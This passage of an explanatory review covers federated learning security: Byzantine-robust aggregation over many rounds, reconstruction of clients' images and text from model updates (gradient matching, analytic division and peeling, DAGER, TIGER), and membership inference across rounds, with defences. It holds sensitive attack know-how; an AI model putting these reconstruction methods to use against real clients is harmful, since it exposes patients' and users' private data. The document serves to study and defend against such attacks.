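With β = 0.99, this averages over roughly the last 100 rounds. If honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1, their averages have a standard deviation of only about 0.07. A Byzantine node that always sends the honest mean plus 1 is hard to spot in a single round, since about one honest node in six sends something higher. But its average is about 14 standard deviations from the honest mean. The attacker can deviate less to stay hidden, but then it does less harm.

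Combined with a suitable robust rule, this brings the error down to zero in the long run. Ignoring constants, the squared gradient, averaged over *T* rounds, is at most

√( (σ² / *T*) · (1/*n* + δ) )

Running a hundred times as many rounds therefore makes the bound ten times smaller. Under these conditions, more rounds reduce the attackers' influence, which is the opposite of what the second claim of Supeksala and colleagues implies for tampering. The constants are poor, however. For centred clipping, the proof covers at most 10% Byzantine nodes and has a factor of 4,000 in the error of a single aggregation.

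Nodes could also reduce the noise by using larger batches, but Dorfman and colleagues calculate that the batches would have to grow in proportion to *T*. For 1,000 rounds, each node would compute on the order of a million gradients instead of a thousand.

The theorem also assumes that all nodes draw their data from the same distribution. If one hospital treats mostly older patients, its gradients differ from the others in much the same way every round, and averaging over time doesn't remove that difference. Ruan and colleagues measure such differences by *G*², the part of the average squared gap between a node's true gradient and the overall one that doesn't shrink as the overall gradient does. In the simplest case, the lasting error is of the order of

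κσ² + κ*G*² without momentum, and κ*G*² with it

Ruan and colleagues prove matching lower bounds by constructing a rule that makes a small permitted error in every round, so that the errors add up to a steady drift. That rule is artificial, so the result doesn't show that the median or Krum performs this badly. But they also cite an earlier bound that applies to every deterministic robust algorithm. Under that bound, with 10 Byzantine nodes out of 50, the error is at least roughly *G*²/3. In their tests without attackers, momentum brought robust rules close to plain averaging when nodes had similar data and very small batches, but it made almost no difference when nodes had very different data and larger batches.

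Worker momentum averages a node's gradients over rounds, so it requires nodes that take part repeatedly. A hospital that joins every round builds up a history, but a phone that joins once has no earlier gradients to average. Privacy, however, is easier to protect for a node that joins once than for one that joins every round.

### Attackers who change identity

If the attacker can take over different nodes in each round, the two situations no longer differ. Karimireddy and colleagues note that their lower bound then applies to all algorithms, including those with memory. They suggest registering all participants in advance, which keeps out fake nodes but doesn't stop an intruder who moves between registered machines.

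Momentum can fail as a defense even if the attacker changes nodes only occasionally. Dorfman and colleagues construct an attack on three nodes, only one of which is Byzantine at any time. After the attacker leaves a node, that node's running average stays contaminated for a while, which gives the attacker time to contaminate the next. To get the best guarantee over *T* rounds, designers average over about √*T* of them. If *T* is 10,000, the average covers about 100 rounds, and the attacker has to move about every 33 rounds, or about 300 times in all, to keep all three nodes biased.

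Their alternative, DynaBRO, does not use history. In each round the server draws a random batch size, which is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Every node computes its gradient for the same model on one example, on half the batch and on the whole batch. The server combines each of the three sets of gradients with a robust rule. It then subtracts the half-batch result from the whole-batch result, multiplies the difference by the batch size and adds it to the single-example result. On average over the random draws, the bias is as small as if every round had used the largest batch, but the average amount of computation per round grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

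Because each step uses only gradients from the current round, attackers gain nothing by changing identity between rounds. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which assumes the noise in each message is fixed, because nodes here reduce the noise by computing more. Changing identity during a round, while nodes are still working through a batch, can do damage. With an extra filter for suspiciously large corrections, the method can withstand about √*T* rounds with such changes before the guarantee gets worse. The proof requires that nodes have similar data and that the noise has a hard upper limit.

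Dorfman and colleagues also varied how often the set of Byzantine nodes changed, in an experiment where 17 nodes, 8 of them Byzantine, learned to classify handwritten digits. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the set was redrawn at random every 100 rounds. With β = 0.9, which averages over about ten rounds, momentum still worked when the set changed every 20 rounds. Their own method did about equally well at every frequency, even when the set changed every five rounds.

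### Fewer rounds

The idea that more rounds help the attacker goes back at least to *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (Su and Xu, 2019). A node with plenty of data could train alone and send its result once, but when each node has little data, the server has to query the nodes repeatedly, and "such close interaction gives the adversary more chances to foil the learning process". Su and Xu offer this as motivation and don't prove it.

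Chen and colleagues had already shown that a few rounds can be enough. Their server divides the nodes into groups, averages the gradients within each group, and takes the geometric median of the averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. With 12 nodes in six groups of two, two Byzantine nodes can spoil at most two of the six averages. For linear regression, the distance from the best model after *t* rounds is at most

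0.933^*t* · (starting distance) + *c* · √(*dq* / *N*)

where *d* is the number of parameters, *q* the number of Byzantine nodes, *N* the total number of examples, and *c* a constant. The first term halves every ten rounds, so the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of *N*. Going from a million examples to a billion takes about one and a half times as many. The second term is the lasting damage, and it doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so the attacker's extra chances don't add up.

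This holds even if the attacker picks new nodes every round, because each node uses all of its data each time. Honest gradients therefore contain error from the limited sample but no new noise each round. If each parameter's gradient has variance 1 for a single example, a node's gradient over *N*/*m* examples has a total variance of *dm*/*N*, where *m* is the number of nodes. Multiplying this by the Byzantine fraction *q*/*m* gives *dq*/*N*, the square of the lasting error, which has the same form as Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound. Su and Xu later reduced the error to the order of √(*q*/*N*) + √(*d*/*N*). With a million examples, 100 parameters and 10 Byzantine nodes, and ignoring constants, the error falls from 0.032 to 0.013, compared with 0.010 without attackers. Both papers assume a loss that is strongly convex on average and similar data at every node.

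When the server picks a random sample of clients each round, more rounds bring more risk, because any draw might produce a Byzantine majority. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) starts with the extreme case of one client per round. If 1% of clients are Byzantine, the chance of never picking one is 37% over 100 rounds and about 0.004% over 1,000. A modest sample size makes a Byzantine majority unlikely. If 10% of clients are Byzantine, then by the paper's formula, 25 clients per round are enough to avoid a Byzantine majority throughout 1,000 rounds with 99% probability, and 31 are enough for 10,000 rounds.

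Designers can also save rounds by having clients do more local steps, as in FedAvg. Su and Xu left open whether this would help when some nodes are Byzantine. The worry is that honest clients with different data drift apart as they train locally, so an attacker is harder to spot. Allouah and colleagues find that local steps can nevertheless help. With *K* local steps, the lasting error is of the order of

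(Byzantine fraction of the sample) · (σ² / *K* + ζ²)

where ζ² measures how much the clients' data differ. An update made of *K* steps averages out much of the noise. If σ² = 4 and ζ² = 1, the second factor falls from 5 with one step to 1.4 with ten, but never below 1. An earlier bound by Data and Diggavi grew in proportion to *K* instead, but an upper bound that grows doesn't show that the actual error does.

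Much depends on the size of the local steps. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) bounds the average squared distance between honest clients' models and the shared model. Going from 2 to 20 local steps raises this bound 190-fold if the step size is fixed, but less than doubles it if clients shrink their steps in proportion. The favourable result of Allouah and colleagues relies on such reduced step sizes. The server can compensate for small local steps by taking a larger step.

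*FUSE* (2026), a defence that compares updates with directions the server trusts, has the same problem. After more local training, honest updates move away from those directions and attacks "gain room". Its guarantees therefore apply only to small numbers of local steps, and a designer who uses many local steps to save rounds can't rely on them.

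## Experiments that reconstruct data from one update

The privacy proofs limit what any attacker could learn, but a hospital can't use them to determine whether somebody could rebuild a scan from the update it has just sent. Researchers test this by attempting the attack themselves, typically by taking the server's place and trying to recover one client's data from its update in a single round. They have often succeeded, so *Threats to Federated Learning* was wrong to list reconstruction as an attack that needs several rounds. The danger depends heavily on the model and the method of attack.

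### Gradient matching

The server has the model it sent out, so it can compute the gradient that any input would produce. In gradient matching, it starts from a guess, usually random noise, and compares the guess's gradient with the one the client sent. It then changes the guess slightly to bring the two gradients closer, and repeats this thousands of times.

Suppose a model predicts *wx* + *b*, with *w* = 1 and *b* = 0, the correct answer is 0, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for *w* is then *x*². If the client reports 9 for this gradient, the server can search for *x* by guessing. A guess of 2 gives 4, which is too small, so the server raises the guess until it reaches 3. If it starts at −2, it ends up at −3, which fits equally well. The gradient for *b* equals *x*, so the server can use it to tell 3 from −3. An image has thousands of unknown numbers, and many different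 images may produce almost the same gradient.

For images, the server usually looks for the *x* that minimises

1 − cos(*g*(*x*), *g*\*) + λ · TV(*x*)

where *g*\* is the client's gradient and *g*(*x*) is the guess's. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term favours smooth images, and λ sets how strongly.

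Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient matching in 2019, using small networks. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues added the cosine and the smoothness term, and attacked larger networks at higher resolution. According to Valadi, Beerens and colleagues in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025, revised 2026), the basic objective has hardly changed since.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested the 2020 method under many conditions. It recovered images less well with larger batches, higher resolution and deeper networks. One image was harder to recover with the image classifier ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 with the shallower ResNet-18. Trained models also leaked less than untrained ones, because training makes the gradients of different images more alike. Images with the same label have similar gradients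 too. In a batch of four small images, the typical pixel error was about 8% of the brightness range when all the labels differed and 20% when they all matched.

### Dividing one gradient by another

Analytic recovery computes the input without guessing. It works on networks whose first layer is fully connected and uses ReLU. In a fully connected layer, every neuron has a weight for every input number. ReLU is a function that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0.

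Take an input of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. A neuron computes *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* and passes *z* on if it is positive. Let *c* be the rate at which the loss changes with *z*. By the chain rule:

- the weight gradients are *c* · *x*₁ and *c* · *x*₂
- the bias gradient is *c*
- dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives *x*₁ and *x*₂

The server doesn't need the value of *c*, because dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient cancels it. For example, if the input is (3, 5) and *c* is 0.2, the weight gradients are 0.6 and 1.0 and the bias gradient is 0.2, so the division gives 3 and 5.

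If *z* is negative, ReLU outputs 0 and small changes in *z* don't affect the loss. So *c* is 0, and the sample contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. This is why the method can work on batches. A client sends the average gradient over the batch, but if only one sample activates a neuron, that neuron's gradient comes from that sample alone, and the ratio gives the sample exactly.

If two samples activate the neuron, the ratio mixes them. If the second sample is (1, 9), with *c* = −0.1, its weight gradients are −0.1 and −0.9. Without the division by the batch size, which cancels in the ratio, the server receives weight gradients of 0.5 and 0.1 and a bias gradient of 0.1. The ratio is (5, 1), which is neither sample and does not lie between them.

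### Subtracting each recovered sample

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, found a way to undo such mixtures. Suppose another neuron responds only to the second sample, so its ratio gives (1, 9). The server runs this sample through its own copy of the model to find the sample's contribution to the first neuron, which is −0.1 and −0.9 for the weights and −0.1 for the bias. Subtracting these leaves 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2, and the ratio is now (3, 5). In a larger batch, each sample the server removes may leave another as the only one contributing to some neuron, so the server can repeat the process.

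The server also needs each sample's label, because the sample's contribution to the gradient depends on it. It tries every possible label and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. If no label fits, the candidate is a mixture of samples, and the server doesn't subtract it because doing so would corrupt later reconstructions. This test lets the server tell which reconstructions are genuine without seeing the client's data.

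Earlier attacks recovered only the samples that were isolated from the start. A neuron divides the input space with a flat boundary, so it can only isolate samples on the outside of the batch (the corners of its convex hull). Boenisch and colleagues recovered about half of a batch of 100 this way, even with a server that had tampered with the weights. Subtracting the recovered samples leaves samples from the middle of the batch on the outside, where neurons can isolate them.

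Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the attack on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. In the passive version, the server sends out an ordinary model with random initial weights and only reads the reply.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
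| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (smartphone sensor readings) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Their reported recovery rate of 94 to 100% for batches of up to 128 holds for ImageNet but not for every kind of image. Recovery drops sharply between batch sizes of 128 and 256. In one batch of 256, the server recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 samples in successive passes, then could not get beyond those 61 because every remaining active neuron responded to at least two unknown samples.

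The abstract describes the network as "honestly trained", but the passive tests used untrained networks, so they show what a server could learn in the first round of training from scratch. Recovery might be better or worse in later rounds. The tests also used 64-bit numbers, whereas clients often train with 32 or 16 bits. Coarser rounding would probably hurt this attack more than it would hurt one that uses a single division, because every subtraction carries its errors into later steps.

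To start, the attack needs a neuron that responds to exactly one sample in the batch. Such neurons occur because some respond only to unusual images, such as very dark photographs, while others respond to almost every image. If every neuron instead responded to a random half of the samples, the chance that a given neuron would respond to exactly one sample in a batch of 100 would be about 1 in 10²⁸. The server therefore recovers the unusual images first. If the same held for medical records, patients with rare conditions would be the most exposed.

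A malicious server can recover more samples by setting the biases, which determine how many samples activate each neuron. This active version of the attack recovered 98% of a batch of 300 ImageNet images, even though the server had no similar data.

### Image models that resist

Valadi and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion about gradient matching, even though they gave the attacker favourable conditions. The server knew the labels, the clients switched off dropout (the random disabling of neurons during training), and most tests used one gradient from one image. The researchers also picked target images that looked vulnerable.

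Researchers attacked five modern ImageNet classifiers in their standard form, at a resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. The attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one, Swin-T, and adding a second image to the batch turned that picture almost entirely into noise. Two others revealed traces of the overall colour. Three object detectors, which find and label objects in a picture, also resisted the attack when clients trained them in the usual way.

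The results depended heavily on normalisation, the rescaling of activations inside the network. Batch normalisation uses the mean and spread of the current batch during training, and fixed averages afterwards. When the mean and spread depend on the private image, the gradient becomes a more complicated function of that image and is harder to invert. With fixed averages, the attack recovered faint outlines from the detector YOLOv8-nano, and one version of ResNet-18 that had resisted the attack became vulnerable. The attack still failed on the other two detectors, so normalisation is only part of the explanation.

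Batch normalisation can also help the server. Clients normally send back a running average of each mean, which is 90% the old average and 10% the current batch's mean. If the server sent out 2.0 and gets back 2.3, the client's batch had a mean of 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0. Valadi and colleagues used these exact means to strengthen the attack, which makes it less likely that the models resisted only because the attack was weak.

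Small design changes could reverse the outcome. When Valadi and colleagues adapted Swin-T and its successor SwinV2-T to 32 × 32 pixel images, the attack recovered the images accurately from both. They warn that common medical set-ups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the vulnerable cases more than the resistant ones.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better attack might still work. Valadi and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the gradient itself gives an attacker no usable direction. They moved in a straight line from random noise to the true image, and at each step compared the move towards the image with ten random moves of the same length. For YOLOv8-nano in training mode, 97% of the time at least one random move improved the gradient match more than the move towards the image did. With fixed averages, no random move did. An attacker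 starting from noise therefore has a clear direction to follow when the averages are fixed, but little to follow in training mode.

This test is less informative about the most realistic models. On ImageNet classifiers at full resolution, the move towards the image always did better, even for models that resisted the attack, so the only evidence of their resistance is that the attacks failed. Each setting also had just one target image, and Valadi and colleagues judged success partly by eye. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they counted a score of 0.387 for the classifier Swin-T as a partial success and 0.343 for another classifier, ConvNeXt-T, as a failure. Their results make reconstruction by this method look unlikely for these models, but can't show how often it would succeed over many images.

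### Why both results can hold

One attack fails with two images, while the other is barely affected by 128. Both studies assume that the server can be honest but curious, and both use a single gradient, as in FedSGD, so these assumptions don't explain the difference.

The difference in results comes mostly from the first layer. All the models Valadi and colleagues tested begin with a layer that applies the same small set of weights to each patch of the image. Even a single image contributes many patches to the same weight gradient, so dividing that gradient by the bias gradient gives a mixture of patches. A fully connected layer has separate weights for every pixel, so a neuron that responds to only one image reveals the whole image. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave layers with shared weights to future work.

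Gradient matching has to reconstruct all the images in a batch together, so each extra image adds thousands of unknowns. The division needs just one neuron that only one sample in the batch activated.

Analytic attacks don't always need a malicious server. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi show that an honest-but-curious server can recover nearly whole batches if the model's first layer is fully connected. Valadi and colleagues left out analytic attacks because these typically need a malicious server, and Guo and colleagues also classify them as malicious.

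Modern image classifiers rarely begin with a fully connected layer, but networks for tables of patient records or sensor readings often do. The Swedish hospital project that prompted Valadi and colleagues' study used tabular data, but the study's tests did not include any.

Neither study tested updates that sum several local steps, or passive attacks on a trained network with a fully connected first layer. Both assume that the server sees each client's update separately, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Of the two, only the study by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi includes malicious servers, and only for a single round, although others have built attacks that search over several rounds. Guo and colleagues tried an attack in which the server inserts an extra layer at the start of the model. It recovered at least 60 of 64 images at every batch size, but a client that checks the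 model's structure could notice the extra layer.

Both studies also exclude attacks that use learned priors, in which the attacker uses another trained model to assess whether an image looks realistic. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be much stronger. GradViT, an earlier attack of this kind, reconstructed 224 × 224 images from the gradients of vision transformers. The attacks that Valadi and colleagues tested mostly failed on this type of model.

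However, a realistic picture doesn't prove that the gradient leaked it. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that searches among the outputs of an image generator. When they replaced the client's gradient with random noise, the attack still produced plausible images of the right kind, as long as it had the label. An experiment with a learned prior needs a similar control to show how much information came from the client.

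### Updates that sum several local steps

If the many local steps in a FedAvg update hid the data, communicating less often would improve privacy as well as save bandwidth.

The server knows the model before and after local training, but none of the models in between. If the client takes *T* steps of size η from *w*₀ to *w*ₜ, then

(*w*₀ − *w*ₜ) / (η*T*) = the average of the *T* gradients along the way

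Each gradient in the update comes from a slightly different model and often from a different batch. The server can try to replay the client's training on guessed images, which is slow, or treat the whole update as one gradient, which is inaccurate.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in *NL-SME*. Their server computes the gradient for its guessed images at two points near the line between the starting and final models, then compares the average with the client's update. During the search, it adjusts both the images and the two points.

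In the main experiment, a client trained on 50 small CIFAR-100 images in batches of 10, so 20 passes through the images took 100 steps and 50 passes took 250. The table gives the quality of the reconstructed images as peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (higher is better), with the corresponding typical pixel error as a share of the brightness range.

| Attack | 100 local steps | 250 local steps |
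|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching as of 2020 | 14.9 dB (18%) | 12.0 dB (25%) |
| One point on the line between the models | 21.5 dB (8%) | 18.2 dB (12%) |
| Two points near the line (NL-SME) | 26.1 dB (5%) | 23.9 dB (6%) |

Guo and colleagues concluded that FedAvg can itself resist gradient matching, and recommended taking several local steps as a defence. Their reconstructions under FedAvg never exceeded 15.2 dB, even when the server knew the client's training settings exactly. But they used the 2020 method, which also did badly in Xia and colleagues' comparison, where newer attacks did far better on the same updates. At least for small networks, much of the apparent protection was due to a weak attack.

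The best reconstructed images came from updates with 25 local steps, and quality declined only beyond that. A client that sends one message after 25 steps sends far fewer messages than one that sends an update after every step, but each message may reveal the images just as well.

The distance the model moves probably matters more than the number of steps. Xia and colleagues prove that the error from using a single point is at most a constant times the average distance between that point and the models along the way, plus a term for the differences between batches. Their clients used a step size of 0.004, so 100 steps with similar gradients would move the model about as far as one step with a step size of 0.4. Clients that use larger step sizes would probably be harder to attack.

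The conditions favoured the attacker in other ways. The server knew all the labels and saw the client's update separately. The networks were small and mostly untrained, and the 100 steps went over the same 50 images repeatedly. Reconstruction quality fell as the client's dataset grew from 10 to 200 images. A client that goes once through thousands of examples might also take 100 steps, but its update would mix together far more data.

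In a smaller test on handwritten characters, Xia and colleagues attacked the same client at different stages of training. All six attacks did worse after 20 rounds than at the start. The test covered one client in one training run, but the result agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that trained models leak less. If the pattern holds generally, adding rounds late in training exposes less than adding the same number early on.

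Simple defences helped little against this attack. Dropping 90% of the gradient's elements at each local step lowered the quality of reconstructed handwritten characters only from 24.2 to 23.0 dB. Adding noise lowered it to 15.6 dB, but only at the highest of five noise levels. Xia and colleagues didn't calculate ε for any of these levels or measure how much the noise reduced the model's accuracy.

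### Text from language models

A server can try to recover text by testing each token in the language model's fixed vocabulary. It can't improve the match by changing a word slightly, as it can by making a pixel slightly darker, so text ought to be harder to recover than images in that respect.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. If clients train the table of embeddings, the table's gradient has non-zero rows only for tokens in the client's text, as *AEGIS* (2026) notes. An attacker who sees the gradient can therefore identify tokens in the text without having to test for them. McMahan and colleagues described the same leak for word counts.

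*DAGER* (2024) uses the gradients of the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Each column of such a gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors for the client's tokens. Suppose every vector has three numbers and the text has two tokens, with vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In any weighted sum of these vectors, the third number equals the sum of the other two. The server might receive the columns (2, 1, 3) and (1, −1, 0), work out this rule, and rule out any token whose vector breaks it, such as (1, 1, 0).

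If each vector has three numbers, the weighted sums of three independent token vectors could be any three numbers, and the test would rule nothing out. The vectors in the smallest GPT-2 model have 768 numbers, so the test stops working at around 768 tokens per batch. LLaMA-2 7B can leak much larger batches because its vectors have 4,096 numbers.

After finding the tokens, the server has to put them in order. In models like GPT-2, each position depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, so the server can rebuild the text from left to right and check each continuation against the gradient of a later layer. *DAGER* recovered nearly all the text from GPT-2 at every batch size tested. With BERT, where every position depends on the whole sentence, recovery was nearly perfect only for one or two sentences at a time. The sentences were mostly short, between 4 and 27 words. Recovering a batch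 of 128 on LLaMA-2 took over two hours.

Newer attacks work better on longer texts and larger batches. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) combined continuous adjustment with a search over tokens, and argued that researchers had underestimated the threat in practical training. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) build candidate sentences from a pool of likely tokens, using a language model to score their fluency. They then compute each candidate's gradient and look for a small set of sentences whose gradients add up to the client's.

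With eight film reviews in a batch, *DAGER* wrongly put the name Ned Kelly into a sentence about geographically different accents, while Li and Li's newer attack recovered the sentence correctly. Li and Li tested inputs of up to 512 tokens on models with as many as 8 billion parameters, and recovered meaningful text even from batches of 128. They don't claim that the method always works. Because it is biased toward fluent sentences, some of its errors may look like genuine text.

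Noise used to stop these attacks more easily, because *DAGER* has to decide whether a token fits the pattern exactly. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the token vectors gradually towards the pattern. On the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-4B, their attack scored over 70% on a measure of word overlap with noise of up to 0.001 in the gradient, at levels where *DAGER* recovered almost nothing. They call this the first successful reconstruction against differential privacy in federated learning. But ε depends on both the noise level and how large a gradient the client may send, so the result shows that some amounts of noise are too small and doesn't contradict the guarantee itself.

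*SOMP* and the attacks before it all rely on information available to the server, but in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), the attacker is a client. A client never receives another client's update directly, but it can subtract one round's shared model from the next to find the combined change.

### Low-rank adapters

Many clients now fine-tune a large model without changing most of its weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze each large weight matrix and train two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 4, the client trains 2 × 4 × 768 = 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. It sends the server only the gradients of those 6,144 numbers, so the server has far fewer values from which to reconstruct the client's data.

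When clients send only adapter updates, the server can receive fewer numbers than it needs to reconstruct an image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. A client training a vision transformer with 12 layers and rank-4 adapters on two matrices per layer sends 12 × 2 × 6,144 = 147,456. A CIFAR image of 32 × 32 pixels has only 3,072. Guo and colleagues found that their attack on adapted vision transformers worked fairly well on small images and failed on large ones. They also found that smaller models leaked less, perhaps because their adapters have fewer parameters.

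*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tries to fill the gap with an image generator, which restricts the search to realistic pictures. Valadi and colleagues excluded this kind of learned prior. With it, it is again unclear how much of the picture comes from the client rather than from the generator.

Work on text has also been slow to cover adapters. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier attacks assumed clients would train the whole model. *DAGER*'s test can fail on adapters because a rank-4 adapter reveals at most four weighted sums of the token vectors. In the example with three-number vectors, a server that saw only the column (2, 1, 3) couldn't work out the rule, and neither of the two real tokens is a multiple of that column.

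*MineGrad* (2026) gets around this limit. Its experiments simulate 100 users who fine-tune RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, on sequences of 16 tokens. *DAGER* became much less accurate when the rank fell below 16, while *MineGrad* still recovered tokens at a rank of 4. *MineGrad* worked better with higher ranks and worse with longer sequences. Lowering the adapter's rank to save bandwidth therefore also reduces leakage, but it may not keep the text private.

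## Experiments that vary the number of rounds

An attacker who has one update can often learn more by waiting for further rounds. To test whether waiting helps, researchers need to vary the number of rounds, or the number the attacker sees, and keep everything else the same. Many experiments run an attack over hundreds of rounds without this comparison, so they show that the attack works in long training but not that the length of training is the reason.

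### Following a record through training

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether a certain client trained on it. If the client is a cancer clinic, the answer may reveal a diagnosis.

Models usually fit the data they trained on better than similar data they have never seen, and the difference tends to grow during training. Suppose a server runs two patients' records through each model that a hospital sends back. The losses might be 2.3, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.1 on the first record, and 2.4, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.4 on the second. The server can learn almost nothing from the first model's losses, but the full sequences suggest that the hospital trained on the first record and not the second.

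Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021), in *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, trained a small neural network to recognise such sequences. They used the probability each model gives to the correct label, not the loss. Four clients trained the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-100, going through their data once per round. The attacker always saw five of the target client's models, but from different stages of training. Random guessing would be right half the time.

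| Rounds observed | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 64.0% |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 82.2% |
| 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 | 86.4% |
| 100, 150, 200, 250, 300 | 89.5% |

The number of models was the same in every row, so the 25-point difference comes from which rounds the attacker observed. Observing more rounds helped much less. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, observing 30 rounds instead of 5 raised the attack's accuracy only from 60.1% to 62.3%. On CIFAR-100, observing the last ten rounds gave 87.9%, slightly less than observing five rounds spread over the last 200.

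Models from later rounds leak more because they have memorised their training data. By the end of the 300 rounds, AlexNet classified 99% of its training images correctly but only 36% of new ones. Zari and colleagues remark that the server might well have stopped earlier, in which case many of the rounds increased the leakage without making the model much more useful.

Their attacker needs a lot of help, because it has to learn from 2,000 records that it already knows to be in the client's data. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedMIA*, avoid this by using the other clients for comparison. The server works in three steps:

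1. It computes the gradient that the record would produce on the shared model, and measures how closely each client's update points in the same direction (the cosine similarity).
2. It fits a normal distribution to the similarities of the other clients, most of whom can't have the record.
3. It calculates what share of that distribution lies below the target client's similarity, and averages this share over all rounds.

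Suppose the other clients' similarities in one round average 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the target's similarity is 0.03. The share is then 84%. This is weak evidence by itself, since a client without the record would score 84% or more about one time in six. Over 100 rounds, however, that client's average would be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, if the scores were independent. If the target averages 70% over those rounds, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

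Real rounds aren't independent. A record that merely resembles those of the hospital's other patients may score high in every round, and averaging over rounds doesn't remove that error.

Zhu and colleagues compared their attack with earlier ones over 300 rounds with ten clients. The table gives the share of members that each attack identified when limited to mislabelling one non-member in 1,000 as a member. The first column of results appears to use a single round. DermNet is a collection of photographs of skin diseases.

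| Model and data | Gradient similarity, once | Gradient similarity, averaged over rounds | FedMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 7.3% | 54.7% | 67.0% |
| AlexNet, DermNet | 9.5% | 41.0% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 5.5% | 44.0% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-18, DermNet | 0.7% | 19.9% | 31.8% |

These gains look far larger than the two points that Zari and colleagues got from extra rounds on Purchase100, in large part because they are measured differently. Another common measure, the AUC, is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaging over rounds raised the AUC only from 0.80 to 0.85, while the share of members identified with few false positives rose eightfold. Extra rounds seem to improve the overall ranking a little but make the attacker far more certain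 about some records, which matters more to a patient whose record is among them.

FedMIA works better in some settings than in others. On DermNet with ResNet-18, tracking the loss over rounds identified slightly more members than the version of FedMIA in the table. On diffusion models, which generate images, FedMIA identified at most 4.5% of members. Zhu and colleagues also prove that any record their average flags would have been flagged in at least one round. This follows from the definition of an average and doesn't show that extra rounds make the attack more accurate.

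### Training on each record less often

In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks that follow models over time, including two versions of FedMIA, on three image datasets. They found that the gap in loss between members and non-members widened markedly after 60 rounds. In their main test, ten clients trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for up to 100 rounds. Without any defence, the seven attacks had an average AUC of 0.77, and the best reached 0.89.

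Bai and colleagues did not vary how many rounds the attacker saw, but their results can be compared with those of Zhu and colleagues, who used the same model, data and number of clients. The same version of FedMIA identified 69% of members in Zhu and colleagues' 300-round runs and 12% in Bai and colleagues' 100-round runs. The extra rounds may explain part of this difference, though the two teams probably trained their models differently in other ways too. How the data were divided among clients mattered at least as much. When Bai and colleagues gave the clients very uneven mixtures of classes, the attack identified 76% of members, also in 100 rounds.

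Their defence, CoFedMID, keeps the number of rounds and reduces how often clients use each record. In each round, every member of a cooperating group of clients trains on only some of the classes in its data, and the number of classes shrinks from 50 to 20 during training. Clients later bring back a few of the omitted examples that help accuracy most. They also add noise to their updates, and this noise cancels out when the server averages the updates.

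When only two of the ten clients were in the group, the defence cut the average AUC from 0.77 to about 0.54. (Bai and colleagues report 0.52, but their seven individual results average 0.54.) The shared model's accuracy fell by one percentage point from 46%. Training with differentially private noise brought six of the seven attacks close to random guessing, but left the strongest, SeqMIA, with an AUC of 0.81.

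When half the clients used only the first part of the defence, the AUC of FedMIA fell from 0.82 to 0.51 and that of SeqMIA from 0.89 to 0.59, while the model lost four points of accuracy. Under the full defence, clients trained on most records only about half as often as without it. These results suggest that the risk to a record depends more on how often a client trains on it than on the number of rounds. However, the changing classes also make it harder for an attacker to connect a client's data with its updates, which may partly explain the lower AUCs.

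Passive attackers, who only observe, are hard to detect. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes detecting attackers from the updates they send, but acknowledges that its timing check misses passive attacks and that FedMIA makes these attacks stronger.

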